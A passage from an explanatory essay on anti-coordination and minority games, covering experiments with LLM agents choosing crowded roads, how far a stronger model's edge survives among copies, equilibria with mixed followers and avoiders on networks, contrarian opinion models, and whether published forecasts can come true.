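|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's time on each road | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 minutes |

With no extra information, nearly all the agents switched roads every morning, like the 45 avoiders who all reconsidered at once. The tip alone brought them close to an even split. With the warning, about 96% of them stayed on one road, mostly because each expected the others to leave it. This is not an equilibrium, because at a split of 47 to 3, an agent that switched alone would cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26. The agents could see their own slow trips every day, but none of the ten groups broke this pattern, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

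Twelve groups of 20 people played the same game, half with the travel times and half with the tip and warning. Both halves averaged about 62 minutes, which is what a group of that size would average if everyone chose a road by coin toss. Unlike the agents, whose habits were almost identical, some people nearly always took the road that had been emptier and others nearly always avoided it, so the people's habits may have canceled out.

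Other models responded less strongly to the warning, which added about three minutes to the average trip for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini was allowed to reason before choosing, its average trip under the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default level of reasoning, crowded onto one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes.

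### How many copies an advantage survives

Chong and colleagues asked how much a stronger model helps when only some players have it. Their agents play a version of the minority game in which losers lose a point instead of scoring zero.

Suppose that after a certain run of results the agents with the weaker model lean toward side A. Each picks A with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ measures how predictable they are. Each agent with the stronger model detects the lean and picks B with probability $q$, so $q$ measures how reliable it is. Now count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1. A weaker agent adds $(\frac{1}{2} + \epsilon) - (\frac{1}{2} - \epsilon) = 2\epsilon$ on average, and a stronger agent adds $(1 - q) - q = -(2q - 1)$. If the stronger agents are a share $f$ of the group, the average over everyone is

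$$D(f) = 2\epsilon(1 - f) - (2q - 1)f.$$

While $D$ is positive, A is the larger side and the stronger agents win by picking B. When $D$ is negative, they have made B the larger side themselves. Setting $D$ to zero and solving for $f$ gives the threshold share

$$f^* = \frac{2\epsilon}{2\epsilon + 2q - 1}.$$

If $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $q = 0.8$, the threshold is 0.25. In a group of 100, the average numbers are:

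| Stronger agents | On A | On B | Stronger agents who win | Weaker agents who win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 44 | 80% | 40% |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | About half | About half |
| 50 | 40 | 60 | 20% | 60% |

These figures follow what Chong and colleagues call the herding benchmark, in which every stronger agent acts as if it were the only one. Below the threshold, a stronger agent in a large group earns $2q - 1 + 2\epsilon$ more points per round than a weaker one. Above it, the stronger agent earns that many fewer, so a more reliable model falls further behind.

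In the sharing benchmark, the stronger agents divide between the sides as well as the game allows. With 50 of them, about 30 pick B and win while 20 pick A and lose, so 60% of them win, compared with 40% of the weaker agents. Above the threshold, the stronger agents' advantage is $2\epsilon/f$, which shrinks as they become more common but never becomes negative. It no longer depends on $q$, because the number of winners on the smaller side is limited however well the agents read the crowd.

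Chong and colleagues tested these predictions with 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The prompt explained the rules and listed the last three winning sides, the agent's own recent choices and payoffs, and its total score. It did not mention which models the others used. Each agent wrote up to three sentences of reasoning before choosing. A run lasted 100 rounds, of which the researchers analyzed the last 50. In a second set of runs, every agent also got a private random number between 0 and 1 each round, which it could use or ignore. The table gives the stronger agents' average payoff per round minus that of the weaker ones:

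| Stronger agents among the 11 | Herding predicts | Sharing predicts | Measured | Measured with private random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| 2 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| 6 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.33 | −0.24 |

The results without random numbers are close to the herding benchmark. Chong and colleagues estimated $\epsilon$ at 0.039 and $q$ at 0.737 from the agents' choices, which gives a predicted threshold of 0.14. The measured edge disappeared at a share of about 0.13. The match may be partly luck, since with so few rounds the prediction could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25.

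The single stronger agent's advantage is also uncertain, because the standard error, 0.13, is larger than the advantage. Even with that advantage, the agent lost 0.13 points per round. The loss with six stronger agents is better supported, because it appeared in both runs, at −0.25 and −0.41. But the pilot used only one pair of models, one prompt and one to three runs per setting, and it included no runs with four or five stronger agents.

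Copies of the stronger model acted alike. Their choices had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25 in the mixed groups, while the correlation for the weaker model was close to zero. It is less clear that the stronger model was responding to the crowd, because its choices went against the side the weaker agents leaned toward only 54% of the time. Six agents sharing any rule, even one unrelated to the crowd, would have done almost as badly, because six out of 11 are the majority whichever side they pick.

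When all 11 agents ran the stronger model, each lost 0.40 points per round on average. When all 11 ran the weaker model, each lost 0.26, about the same as agents that choose by coin toss. At a pure equilibrium, with five agents on one side and six on the other, the average loss would be 0.09.

### When private randomness or different models could help

In theory, private randomness can turn herding into sharing. Take the 50 stronger agents from the group of 100, and suppose each ignores the lean two times in three and tosses a fair coin instead. Each then picks B with probability 0.6, which puts about 30 of them on B and balances the two sides. If they toss coins slightly more often than that, B becomes the smaller side and they regain nearly all of the sharing benchmark's edge without agreeing on anything. Chong and colleagues show that the share of choices left to the coin has to exceed

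$$r^* = 1 - \frac{2\epsilon(1 - f)}{(2q - 1)f}.$$

This rate rises with the number of stronger agents. If only 10 of the 100 agents were stronger, the same habit would reduce each stronger agent's chance of winning from 80% to 60% and gain them nothing. A delegate therefore needs to know roughly how many copies of itself are playing, which the agents in the pilot did not know.

A delegate also has to use the randomness it is given. In the pilot, giving agents random numbers nearly removed the correlation between two stronger agents and lowered it among six, but not among three. The obvious rule was to pick A when the number was below one half. Only 58% of the stronger agents' choices matched it, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), models could likewise work out the right mixed strategy and then fail to carry it out. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models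 without a randomizing tool played nearly pure strategies. A tool let them carry out a mix, but not necessarily the equilibrium one, and some stopped using it when their own prize rose.

A more reliable design would have the model suggest the probabilities and ordinary software pick the option. The software could also apply the rule from the five-player game, under which a player who would gain by moving moves only one time in five. Even telling the model to randomize helps somewhat. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, two copies gave the same answer 12% of the time, compared with about 26% when the same models were simply told to differ.

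Using different models helps because their tendencies differ. In the same study, agreement fell from 27% between copies to 8% between different models, without any extra randomness. But this may help less as models improve. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross and So (2026) found that frontier models' actions in simulated financial markets were correlated, and that the correlation was stronger among more capable models.

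Ezaki and colleagues tested a stronger form of variety by putting people and agents on the same roads, all with the tip and the warning. Trips averaged 71 minutes with 15 agents and 5 people, compared with 96 for agents alone. The people learned to take the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes. The agents averaged 80, so they also did better than agents alone, but by much less than the people did.

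## When followers and avoiders are mixed

A group that contains both followers and avoiders may have no pure equilibrium. When only head counts matter, a group made up entirely of avoiders or entirely of followers always has one, so the problem comes from mixing them. How serious it is depends on how many people of each type there are, who sees whose choices, and how quickly.

### One follower and one avoider

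The smallest mixture is the earlier pair of users, one of whom wants to match the other's writing style while the other wants to differ. Game theorists call this game matching pennies, in which the players lay down coins instead of choosing styles. *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents* (Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues, 2019) uses it as its simplest example of a game without a pure equilibrium. Social choice theorists know the same conflict as a clash of rights.

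If both coins show heads, the avoider switches to tails. The follower then switches to tails too, the avoider goes back to heads, and the follower does the same. After these four moves, both coins show heads again.

This circle also rules out a potential function. If a player who gets their wish gains 1, the potential would have to rise by 1 with each of the four moves, or 4 in total. But the players end where they started, so the potential must return to its original value. Vanelli and colleagues extend the argument to larger groups in which everyone watches everyone. They pick one follower and one avoider, hold everybody else fixed, send the two around the same four outcomes, and show that the gains never sum to zero. So one follower among any number of avoiders is enough to remove the guarantee that one-at-a-time moves will stop. The moves may still stop, but showing this takes a separate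 argument.

### Four people who watch one another

Suppose four people each choose A or B, and each compares their choice with the majority of the other three. Nobody ever sees a tie. At a 3 to 1 split, each of the three sees two people on their own side and one on the other, while the person alone sees three on the other side. At 2 to 2, everyone sees one person on their own side and two on the other. So these people are satisfied:

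| Split | On the larger side | On the smaller side |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | Followers | Nobody is there |
| 3 to 1 | Followers | Avoiders |
| 2 to 2 | Avoiders, on both sides | |

A pure equilibrium needs everyone to be satisfied, which leaves few possibilities:

| Group | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| Four followers | All on the same side |
| Three followers, one avoider | The followers on one side, the avoider on the other |
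| Two followers, two avoiders | None |
| One follower, three avoiders | None |
| Four avoiders | Any 2 to 2 split |

One avoider among three followers doesn't stop the group from settling, because the avoider wants to be in the minority and the followers are happy to be the majority. One follower among three avoiders has no stable majority to join, because whichever side the follower joins becomes the larger one, and an avoider then leaves it.

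### The general rule

The same reasoning applies to any even number of people $N$. If the group splits evenly, each person sees $N/2 - 1$ others on their own side and $N/2$ on the other. Avoiders want to stay and followers want to move, so an even split is an equilibrium only if there are no followers.

If the split is uneven, the larger side has at least $N/2 + 1$ people. Each of them sees at least $N/2$ others on that side and at most $N/2 - 1$ on the other side, so followers want to stay and avoiders want to leave. On the smaller side, followers want to leave and avoiders want to stay. An uneven split is therefore an equilibrium only if all the followers are on the larger side and all the avoiders are on the smaller one. So a pure equilibrium exists only if there are no followers or at least $N/2 + 1$ of them.

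With an odd number of people, a pure equilibrium always exists, because a person can see the others evenly split. If there are at least $(N-1)/2$ avoiders, put exactly that many of them on the smaller side and everyone else on the larger. The avoiders on the smaller side are satisfied, and everyone on the larger side sees equal numbers on both sides and gains nothing by moving. If there are fewer avoiders, the followers can fill the larger side by themselves, with all the avoiders on the smaller side. Vanelli and colleagues reach the same rule as a special case of a test that also covers people who need more or less than a majority to change their minds.

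The odd case can be fragile. If two followers and one avoider are on A and two avoiders are on B, the avoider on A sees two other people on each side and has no reason to prefer either. If this avoider moves to B, both followers are outnumbered and want to move there too.

People with fixed tastes change how many followers an equilibrium requires. Of the company's 100 users, 30 always want plain and 25 always want ornate. Suppose some of the 45 avoiders become followers. With 21 or more followers, there is an equilibrium in which the followers all choose plain, giving it at least 51 users, and the remaining avoiders all choose ornate. With 1 to 20 followers there is no equilibrium, so converting a single avoider eliminates all three trillion of the original equilibria.

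### What an assignment can do for two and two

The group of two followers and two avoiders still has an equilibrium in mixed choices, in which each person tosses a fair coin to choose A or B. The majority of the other three is then equally likely to be A or B, so no one can do better by choosing differently. Each person gets their wish half the time, so on average 2 of the 4 are satisfied.

A central chooser can satisfy three of the four people by putting both followers and one avoider on A and the other avoider alone on B. The avoider on A is with the crowd and would like to leave. No assignment satisfies all four, because that would be a pure equilibrium and none exists here.

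If people are free to move, the arrangement does not last. The avoider on A joins the other one on B, which leaves the followers outnumbered. The followers may then move to B one by one until all four people are there. An avoider then moves to A, which restores the original arrangement with the sides reversed. Along this route, the number of satisfied people falls from 3 to 2 to 1, then rises back to 3.

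If the chooser can hold people to their places, the two avoiders can take turns being alone. Each avoider then gets their wish half the time, as with coins, while the followers always get theirs. This is a Pareto improvement on the coins, but it favors the followers. To treat everyone equally, the chooser can use this arrangement two days in three and split the group 2 to 2 on the third, which satisfies both avoiders and neither follower. Everyone then gets their wish two-thirds of the time.

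### Large groups can settle in total

Even without a pure equilibrium, the totals can sometimes stay nearly constant. Suppose the 100 users with one follower and 44 avoiders are split 50 to 50 and move one at a time. The follower switches, which makes the split 51 to 49. An avoider on the larger side then switches, which restores 50 to 50 and makes the follower want to switch again. Somebody always wants to move, but the totals never change by more than one.

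Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2023), in *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics*, study mixed groups in which everyone sees the whole group and one randomly chosen person reconsiders at a time. They prove that although people may keep switching forever, the swings in the share of people on each side shrink toward zero as the population grows. If everyone reacts to a simple majority and avoiders outnumber followers, the share on each side approaches one half. If followers outnumber avoiders, the followers gather on one side and the avoiders take the other.

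In one of the paper's examples, groups of 28 and 56 people either stopped changing or kept fluctuating around a share of 6/7, depending on where they started. In larger groups with the same mixture, the fluctuation disappeared. A company that only needs to know how many users choose each style could treat such a population as settled, even though individual users keep changing their settings.

Differences in how sensitive people are can have a similar effect, even if everyone moves at once. Vanelli and colleagues give each person a threshold, which is the share of people on A at which that person changes sides. When the share on A is $z$, followers with thresholds below $z$ choose A, and so do avoiders with thresholds above $z$. If 40% of a very large population are followers and both types have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share who now want A is

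$$H(z) = 0.4z + 0.6(1 - z) = 0.6 - 0.2z.$$

The only fixed point is $z = 0.5$. If 90% start on A and everyone revises at once, the share goes to 42%, then 51.6%, then 49.7%. If instead everyone had a threshold of exactly one half, the same population would swing between 40% and 60% forever. For any smooth spread of thresholds, $H$ is continuous, so a very large population has at least one fixed point, though the share can still overshoot it when $H$ is steeper.

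### Who sees whom

So far everyone has watched the whole group, but on a network people watch only their neighbors. Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, show that a network with only followers or only avoiders reaches an equilibrium with probability one. This holds for every pattern of links and every set of thresholds, even if people sometimes revise their choices at the same time, as long as they don't always do so. Ramazi and colleagues conclude that endless cycles must have another cause, such as imitation or a mixture of the two types.

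In the simplest case, people react to the majority of their neighbors, and a potential explains why their choices settle. If everyone is an avoider, the potential is the number of links between people with different choices. An avoider moves only if that creates more of these links than it removes, so the number rises with every move and the moves must stop. If everyone is a follower, the potential is the number of links between people with the same choice.

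The argument holds only when links run both ways, so it does not apply to Ann, Bob and Carol, who each watch only one of the others. If each of them watched both, any 2 to 1 split would be an equilibrium.

When the types are mixed, whether an equilibrium exists can depend on the network. *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2020) shows that a pure equilibrium exists if the followers are cohesive. For people who react to a majority, this means that at least half of each follower's neighbors are also followers. If all the followers then choose A, none of them gains by switching, whatever the avoiders do. With the followers' choices fixed, the avoiders can settle among themselves. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (2021), by the same group, also examines when people who keep switching to their best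 reply will reach such an equilibrium.

Two followers and two avoiders have no pure equilibrium when all four watch one another, but they can have one if they sit in a row and watch only the people next to them. In the order follower, follower, avoider, avoider, they can choose A, A, B, A, and nobody gains by switching. In the order follower, avoider, follower, avoider, they have no pure equilibrium. The follower at one end must match the avoider next to them, and the avoider at the other end must differ from the follower next to them. Whatever the two people in the middle choose, one of them will want to switch.

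The shape of a network also affects how many equilibria there are and how long people take to find one. In *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025) studied networks in which everyone is the same type and one random person revises at a time. In one example, hubs form a chain, and each has several followers connected only to it. If each hub has three followers and everyone reacts to a majority, each cluster can hold its own opinion, so ten hubs allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equilibria.

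A network that suits followers may suit avoiders badly, and vice versa. Tightly knit neighborhoods reduced the number of equilibria for followers, since one choice tends to take over a whole cluster, but increased it for avoiders. When the average distance between people was greater, followers took longer to settle and avoiders settled faster.

### When everyone revises at once

Timing can stop these results from holding. Grabisch, Poindron and Rusinowska (2019), in *A model of anonymous influence with anti-conformist agents*, consider people who answer yes or no in each period, after seeing how many said yes in the previous one. Followers become more likely to say yes as that number rises, and avoiders less likely. Below a lower limit, all followers say no and all avoiders say yes. Above an upper limit, the reverse happens. Between the limits, each person's answer is partly random.

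Suppose the limits are 40% and 60% for everyone. In a very large population, the long run depends on the share of avoiders:

| Share of avoiders | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | Everyone gives the same answer |
| Up to 40% | Followers give one answer and avoiders the other, permanently |
| Between 40% and 60% | Any set of people may say yes in any period |
| 60% or more | Followers and avoiders swap answers every period |
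| Everyone | All say yes, then all say no, and so on |

Avoiders who would split evenly if they took turns never settle here. The randomness between the limits does not prevent this, because chance eventually moves the group past one of the limits, and from then on everyone moves together. To settle, they would need some persistent chance of staying put, as with the rule of moving only one time in five.

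Grabisch and colleagues find 20 possible long-run patterns, and complete agreement is not one of them when both followers and avoiders are present. A few avoiders can even reverse everyone else's opinion, but only if people respond differently to yes and no, as they might to a new technology. Suppose the lower limit is 10%, the upper limit is 50%, and the chance of saying yes changes steadily between them. In this example, 20% of people are avoiders and everyone starts at no.

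All the avoiders switch to yes, and their 20% is enough for followers to start switching too. The share of yes answers then rises, on average, to 35%, then 57.5%, then 80%, where it stays. By then all the followers say yes and all the avoiders have gone back to no. This cannot happen when the limits are symmetric, such as 40% and 60%.

*Hipsters on Networks* (2017) describes a similar reversal in a model of two products competing on a network. Even a small group of avoiders can leave the less established product with most of the buyers.

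### Contrarians in small discussions

The physicist Serge Galam asks how many people must oppose the majority before stable majorities vanish. In *Sociophysics and the Forming of Public Opinion* (2008), people repeatedly meet in random groups of three. After each discussion, most of them adopt the view that had the majority in their group, while a share $c$ of contrarians adopt the opposite view. If a share $a$ of people favored option A before the round, the share afterwards is

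$$a' = (1 - 2c)\left(a^3 + 3a^2(1-a)\right) + c.$$

The expression $a^3 + 3a^2(1-a)$ is the chance that a group of three has a majority for A. An even split is always a fixed point. Near it, each round multiplies the lead of the larger side by $1.5(1 - 2c)$. Without contrarians, a small lead grows by half every round until everyone agrees. At $c = 1/6$ the factor is exactly 1, and beyond that leads shrink. The stable majority gets smaller as $c$ approaches this point:

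| Share of contrarians | Size of the stable majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 94% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 15% | 69% |
| 1/6 to 5/6 | None: the split tends to 50–50 |

When contrarians make up more than half of the group, the factor is negative, so the lead switches from one option to the other every round. The lead still shrinks toward zero as long as the share of contrarians is no more than 5/6. Above that share, the two options alternate in the majority forever.

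When everyone watches the whole population, a majority can survive until nearly half the people are avoiders, far above the critical share of one sixth for random groups of three. The critical share is lower in these groups because their majority often differs from the population's, so followers sometimes adopt the minority view even without avoiders. The same calculation gives a critical share of about 23% for groups of five, and it approaches one half as the groups grow.

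Galam uses the model to explain very close elections, such as the American presidential election of 2000. But close elections can have many other causes, including parties that compete for the same voters, and a result near 50–50 is not enough to identify the cause. In the model, each side's total support can also settle while individuals keep changing their minds.

### When the news is old

People who all react to the last round's count are acting on outdated information. In *The hipster effect*, Touboul (2014) isolates this cause by having people switch at separate random times, all using information that is out of date by a fixed delay. Touboul's hipsters are avoiders, and everyone else is a follower.

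When hipsters notice trends without delay, a majority of them keeps the population evenly mixed by cancelling any trend as soon as it appears. If followers are the majority and their choices are not too random, they agree on one option and most hipsters take the other. With a delay, hipsters keep moving away from a trend after it has ended. Because they are all avoiding the same trend, they create the opposite one, notice it too late, and move back together, so they end up looking alike.

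Touboul calculates the delay at which this begins. Let $q$ be the share of hipsters, and let $\beta$ measure how reliably people respond to a trend, with lower values meaning more noise. If everyone's choices carry equal weight, only the combination $\lambda = (2q-1)\beta$ matters. The even mixture becomes unstable when the delay exceeds

$$\tau_c = \frac{\pi - \arctan\sqrt{\lambda^2 - 1}}{2\sqrt{\lambda^2 - 1}}.$$

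In one unit of time, a person who sees no trend switches once on average. For $\lambda = 2$, the critical delay is about 0.60. In simulations, 1,000 people stayed mixed at a delay of 0.5 but swung back and forth together at 0.7. If $\lambda$ is 1 or less, no delay causes swings. Swings therefore require hipsters to be more than three quarters of the population when $\beta = 2$, but only about 58% when $\beta = 6$. Noise helps keep the population mixed because people who respond unreliably do not all overshoot.

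Unequal delays can also keep a population mixed. In another version, people live around a circle and hear about distant people later and less often. A population of only hipsters stayed mixed on small and large circles but swung back and forth together on a medium one. The large circle had the longest delays on average, but they varied so much that people no longer reacted to the same news at the same time.

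Even with no delay, such swings can occur if followers pay close attention to hipsters while hipsters react strongly against followers. The two groups then play matching pennies, with followers trying to match hipsters and hipsters trying to differ from followers. In this case, more noise can sometimes start the swings instead of preventing them.

### People who choose only once

In all of these models, people can reconsider. The problem largely disappears if each person chooses once, after seeing what earlier people did. Ivanik and Lukyanov (2025), in *Contrarian Motives in Social Learning*, study people who want to pick the correct one of two options but also like to be different. A correct choice earns 1, and every choice, correct or not, earns a bonus of $k$ times the share of earlier people who chose the other option. The bonus depends only on past choices, so nobody has to predict a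 crowd that is also reacting to predictions.

If a share $p$ of earlier people chose option 1, the next person chooses it only if their confidence that it is correct reaches

$$\frac{1}{2} + k\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

With $k = 0.2$ and $p = 0.8$, the cutoff is 56%, so a slight lean toward the popular option is no longer enough to make someone choose it. With $k = 2$, the cutoff would be 110%, so no one would join the majority, whatever the evidence.

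A mild taste for being different can make people better informed. In ordinary models of social learning, people who see a large crowd may copy it without checking, and later people then learn nothing new from their choices. Suppose someone in the example with $k = 0.2$ is 70% confident in option 1. Without further information, they would join the majority and expect to earn 0.74. If they could learn which option is correct, they would expect 1.076, because they would sometimes find that it is the rarer one and collect the larger bonus. Information is worth 0.336 to them, compared with 0.30 if they didn't care about being different.

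The effect can reverse for people who would choose the rarer option anyway. At 52% confidence, the same person picks option 0 without checking, and learning the truth is worth about 0.46 instead of 0.48. Ivanik and Lukyanov prove that a stronger desire to be different never lowers the value of information for people who would otherwise join the majority, but they don't make this general claim about everyone else.

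The model avoids the circularity by assuming that people care how rare an option was when they chose it. Someone who picks the rarer writing style today keeps the full bonus even if most later users choose the same style. But an avoider who has to keep using that style would want to switch once it became common.

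## When a published result can survive people's reactions to it

Publishing an aggregate gives people something new to react to. If a poll puts one candidate ahead, followers may join the leader and avoiders may turn to the rival, so the vote may not match the poll. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions make accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. A published result survives only if it is a fixed point, meaning that people's reactions to it produce the same result again.

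### Two articles from 1954

The social scientist Herbert Simon asked in 1954 whether an election forecast can change votes and still come true. He considered bandwagon effects, which move voters toward the candidate who leads the polls, and underdog effects, which move them toward the one who trails. Bandwagon voters act like followers and underdog voters like avoiders, though perhaps for different reasons than followers and avoiders have. Cukierman (1986) argues in *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls* that poorly informed voters can reasonably treat a lead in the polls as evidence of a candidate's ability. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, traces the underdog effect to concerns about fairness, which differ from a wish to stand out. Whether a forecast can come true depends only on how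 people react, whatever their reasons.

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) examines the same question for market prices. Suppose growers plant more of a crop when forecasters announce a high price, so that an announced price of $P$ leads to an actual price of $12 - P/2$. Announcing 10 leads to a price of 7 and announcing 6 leads to a price of 9, but announcing 8 leads to a price of 8, so that forecast comes true.

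Both articles assume that the result is bounded and depends continuously on the announcement, so a small change in the announcement never makes the result jump. Under these conditions, at least one announcement comes true. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) recounts that Grunberg and Modigliani concluded from this that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making a correct private prediction, one the forecaster keeps secret. In their view, publishing the prediction adds no obstacle in principle.

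### Brouwer's theorem on a line

Both proofs use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as Nash's second proof does. In the simplest case, the announcement is a single number between 0 and 1, such as the share of voters who choose option A. The response curve then lies in a square, with the announced share along the bottom and the resulting share up the side. An announcement comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

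The curve shows $R(p)$, the result that follows an announcement of $p$. It cannot be below the diagonal at $p = 0$ or above it at $p = 1$. If $R$ is continuous, the curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, so $R(p) = p$ for at least one $p$.

Brouwer's theorem extends this to results made up of several numbers. Every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself leaves at least one point where it was. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. With three candidates, for example, the possible vote shares form a triangle, and at least one announcement in the triangle comes true.

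### One hundred voters and one poll

Suppose 100 voters choose between A and B. Forty always choose A, 30 always choose B, and the other 30 oppose whichever option the latest poll puts ahead. If the pollster announces that A leads, B wins by 60 votes to 40. If the pollster announces that B leads, A wins by 70 to 30. Neither announcement comes true. A's actual share is 70% when its announced share is below one half and 40% when it is above, so a graph of actual share against announced share jumps over the diagonal, where the two would be equal.

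A milder reaction removes the jump. Let each of the 30 avoiders choose A with probability $1 - p$, where $p$ is the announced share for A. The average result is then

$$R(p) = 0.4 + 0.3(1 - p) = 0.7 - 0.3p.$$

A's expected share of the vote equals $p$ when $p = 0.7/1.3$, or about 0.538. If the pollster announces 53.8% for A, each avoider chooses A with probability 46.2%, which on average adds nearly 14 votes to A's 40 and matches the announcement. The actual count will usually be within three votes of the announced figure, and A will win about nine times in ten.

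If the 30 had been followers, both original announcements would have come true, as in the company's poll on writing styles. Whoever published the poll could then choose the winner without publishing a false forecast.

### Publishing one poll after another

A pollster who does not know how people will react might simply publish each result as the next forecast. With the mild reaction, this works. But suppose the avoiders react more sharply. All 30 choose A if its announced share is below 50%, none do if it is above 60%, and in between the number falls steadily. Between those limits the response is $2.2 - 3p$. An announcement of 55% comes true, because 15 of the avoiders then choose A. Repeated polling does not find it:

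| Announcement | Mild reaction | Sharp reaction |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 56% |
| Second | 58% | 52% |
| Third | 52.6% | 64% |
| Fourth | 54.2% | 40% |
| Fifth | 53.7% | 70% |
| Sixth | 53.9% | 40% |

With the sharp reaction, the forecast starts only one point away from the right figure and ends up alternating between 40% and 70% forever.

The two examples behave differently because their responses have different slopes at the fixed point. If an announcement is slightly off the fixed point, the result is off by about that error multiplied by the slope. A slope of −0.3 turns an error of 10 points into one of 3 points on the other side, while a slope of −3 triples the error each time. On a straight line with a slope of exactly −1, the error stays the same size and changes sides every round. So repeated polling settles from nearby starting points if the slope is between −1 and 1, and it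 oscillates if the slope is below −1. Both examples have 30 avoiders, so the number of avoiders alone does not determine whether the polls settle.

The pollster can still find 55% by adjusting the forecast in smaller steps. After announcing 56% and getting 52%, the pollster could move only a quarter of the way toward the new result, which gives 55%. In this example, repeatedly moving any fixed fraction of the distance below one half also converges on 55%. The pollster could instead keep halving the range that contains the right figure. That figure must lie between 50% and 60%, because announcing 50% produces a higher result (70%) and announcing 60% produces a lower one (40%). The midpoint is 55%, which is the right figure.

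### When the response jumps

In the original case, an announcement that names a leader never comes true, but an announced tie can. If the pollster announces 50–50, the avoiders have no leader to oppose and are equally happy with either option, so A could get anything from 40 to 70 votes. On the square, a vertical line fills the gap in the response and crosses the diagonal at 50%. The announcement comes true if 10 of the 30 avoiders choose A and the other 20 choose B.

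Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers such cases, where an announcement can have many possible results. As in Brouwer's theorem, the announcements must form a closed, bounded and convex set. Each announcement must have at least one possible result, and any mixture of its possible results must also be possible. The graph of the response must also include its own edges. If these conditions hold, at least one announcement is among its own possible results. Without the condition about mixtures, there may be no such announcement. For example, if the 30 avoiders always voted as a bloc, A would get either 40 or 70 votes after a tie was announced, and no announcement would come true.

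The theorem doesn't explain why the avoiders would split in the right way. If each tossed a fair coin, A would get 55 votes on average. Even if each chose A with probability one third, the vote would be tied only about 15% of the time.

The pollster could instead randomize, announcing a tiny lead for A two times in three and a tiny lead for B otherwise. A would then get 40 votes when announced as ahead and 70 when announced as behind. A's average would be 50 votes, almost exactly the average of the announcements, but the pollster would name the wrong winner every time.

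Perdomo (*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find random forecasts that are right on average, even if people's response changes abruptly with the forecast and the forecaster does not know that response in advance. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had shown that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find one. Perdomo's method runs an algorithm that adjusts its forecasts as results come in, then picks one of the past forecasts at random. After $n$ rounds, the average error is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

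Perdomo also shows that forecasts with this kind of accuracy can be of little use. In one example, an event becomes one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point less likely if it is higher. Forecasts that vary randomly around 50% are right on average, but they make the event as unpredictable as a coin toss. A forecast of 0% would be off by one point but far more useful, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time.

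### Do the theorems apply to real votes?

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon had no right to use continuous variables, because votes are whole numbers. Aubert also denied that mathematics alone can establish facts about society, even facts about what is possible. Aubert added that, in any case, experience already shows that published election forecasts can come true. Barrow (1998) makes the first objection too in *In short*, a letter about a review of Barrow's book *Impossibility*. The reviewer, Steven Durlauf, had written that the objection missed the point.

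The first objection is correct, but its importance depends on how much the result changes when the announcement changes. Suppose changing the announcement by one vote never changes the result by more than $k$ votes. As the announced total for A rises from 0 to 100, the result starts at or above it and ends at or below it. At the step where they cross, the gap between them changes by at most $k + 1$ votes, so the announcement on one side of that step is wrong by at most $(k+1)/2$ votes. If $k$ is 1, some announcement is right to within one vote, an error that hardly matters in a large electorate. But when all 30 avoiders react to the announced leader, any announcement that names a leader is wrong by at least 11 votes.

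The second objection is right about what the theorem proves. If voters' response is continuous, at least one possible forecast would come true if published, but only evidence about voters can show whether their response is continuous. Still, Simon was answering the claim that publishing a forecast must make it wrong, and one consistent model is enough to refute that. Past successful forecasts are weaker evidence than Aubert suggests, because some may have come true only because few voters reacted to them.

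Aubert's wider complaint was about the prestige of mathematics. In a 1984 introduction, reprinted in MacTutor's *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*, he suggests that social scientists use sophisticated models to imitate the success of physics. Simon's theorem is open to this criticism if people treat it as a reason to expect accurate polls.

A more practical problem is that the forecaster has to know how people will respond, including, as Palacio-Vera points out, how far they believe the forecast. If half of the 30 mild avoiders ignored the poll and tossed a coin, the correct announcement would move from 53.8% to 54.3%. The change is small, but it could be much larger if more people reacted or reacted more strongly. Palacio-Vera also describes the economist Rothschild's 1964 work on farm prices, with a model in which prices reach equilibrium if the public forecast is perfect but never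 reach it if the forecast is even slightly off.

Forecasting can be easier when people learn from their mistakes. In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each error. If enough people are avoiders, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how far people believe it. If everyone is a follower, the main obstacle is the forecaster's credibility, because everyone's belief in a forecast can make it true.

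Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found another limit in markets where people trade without knowing the future. A statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Models that change their own data

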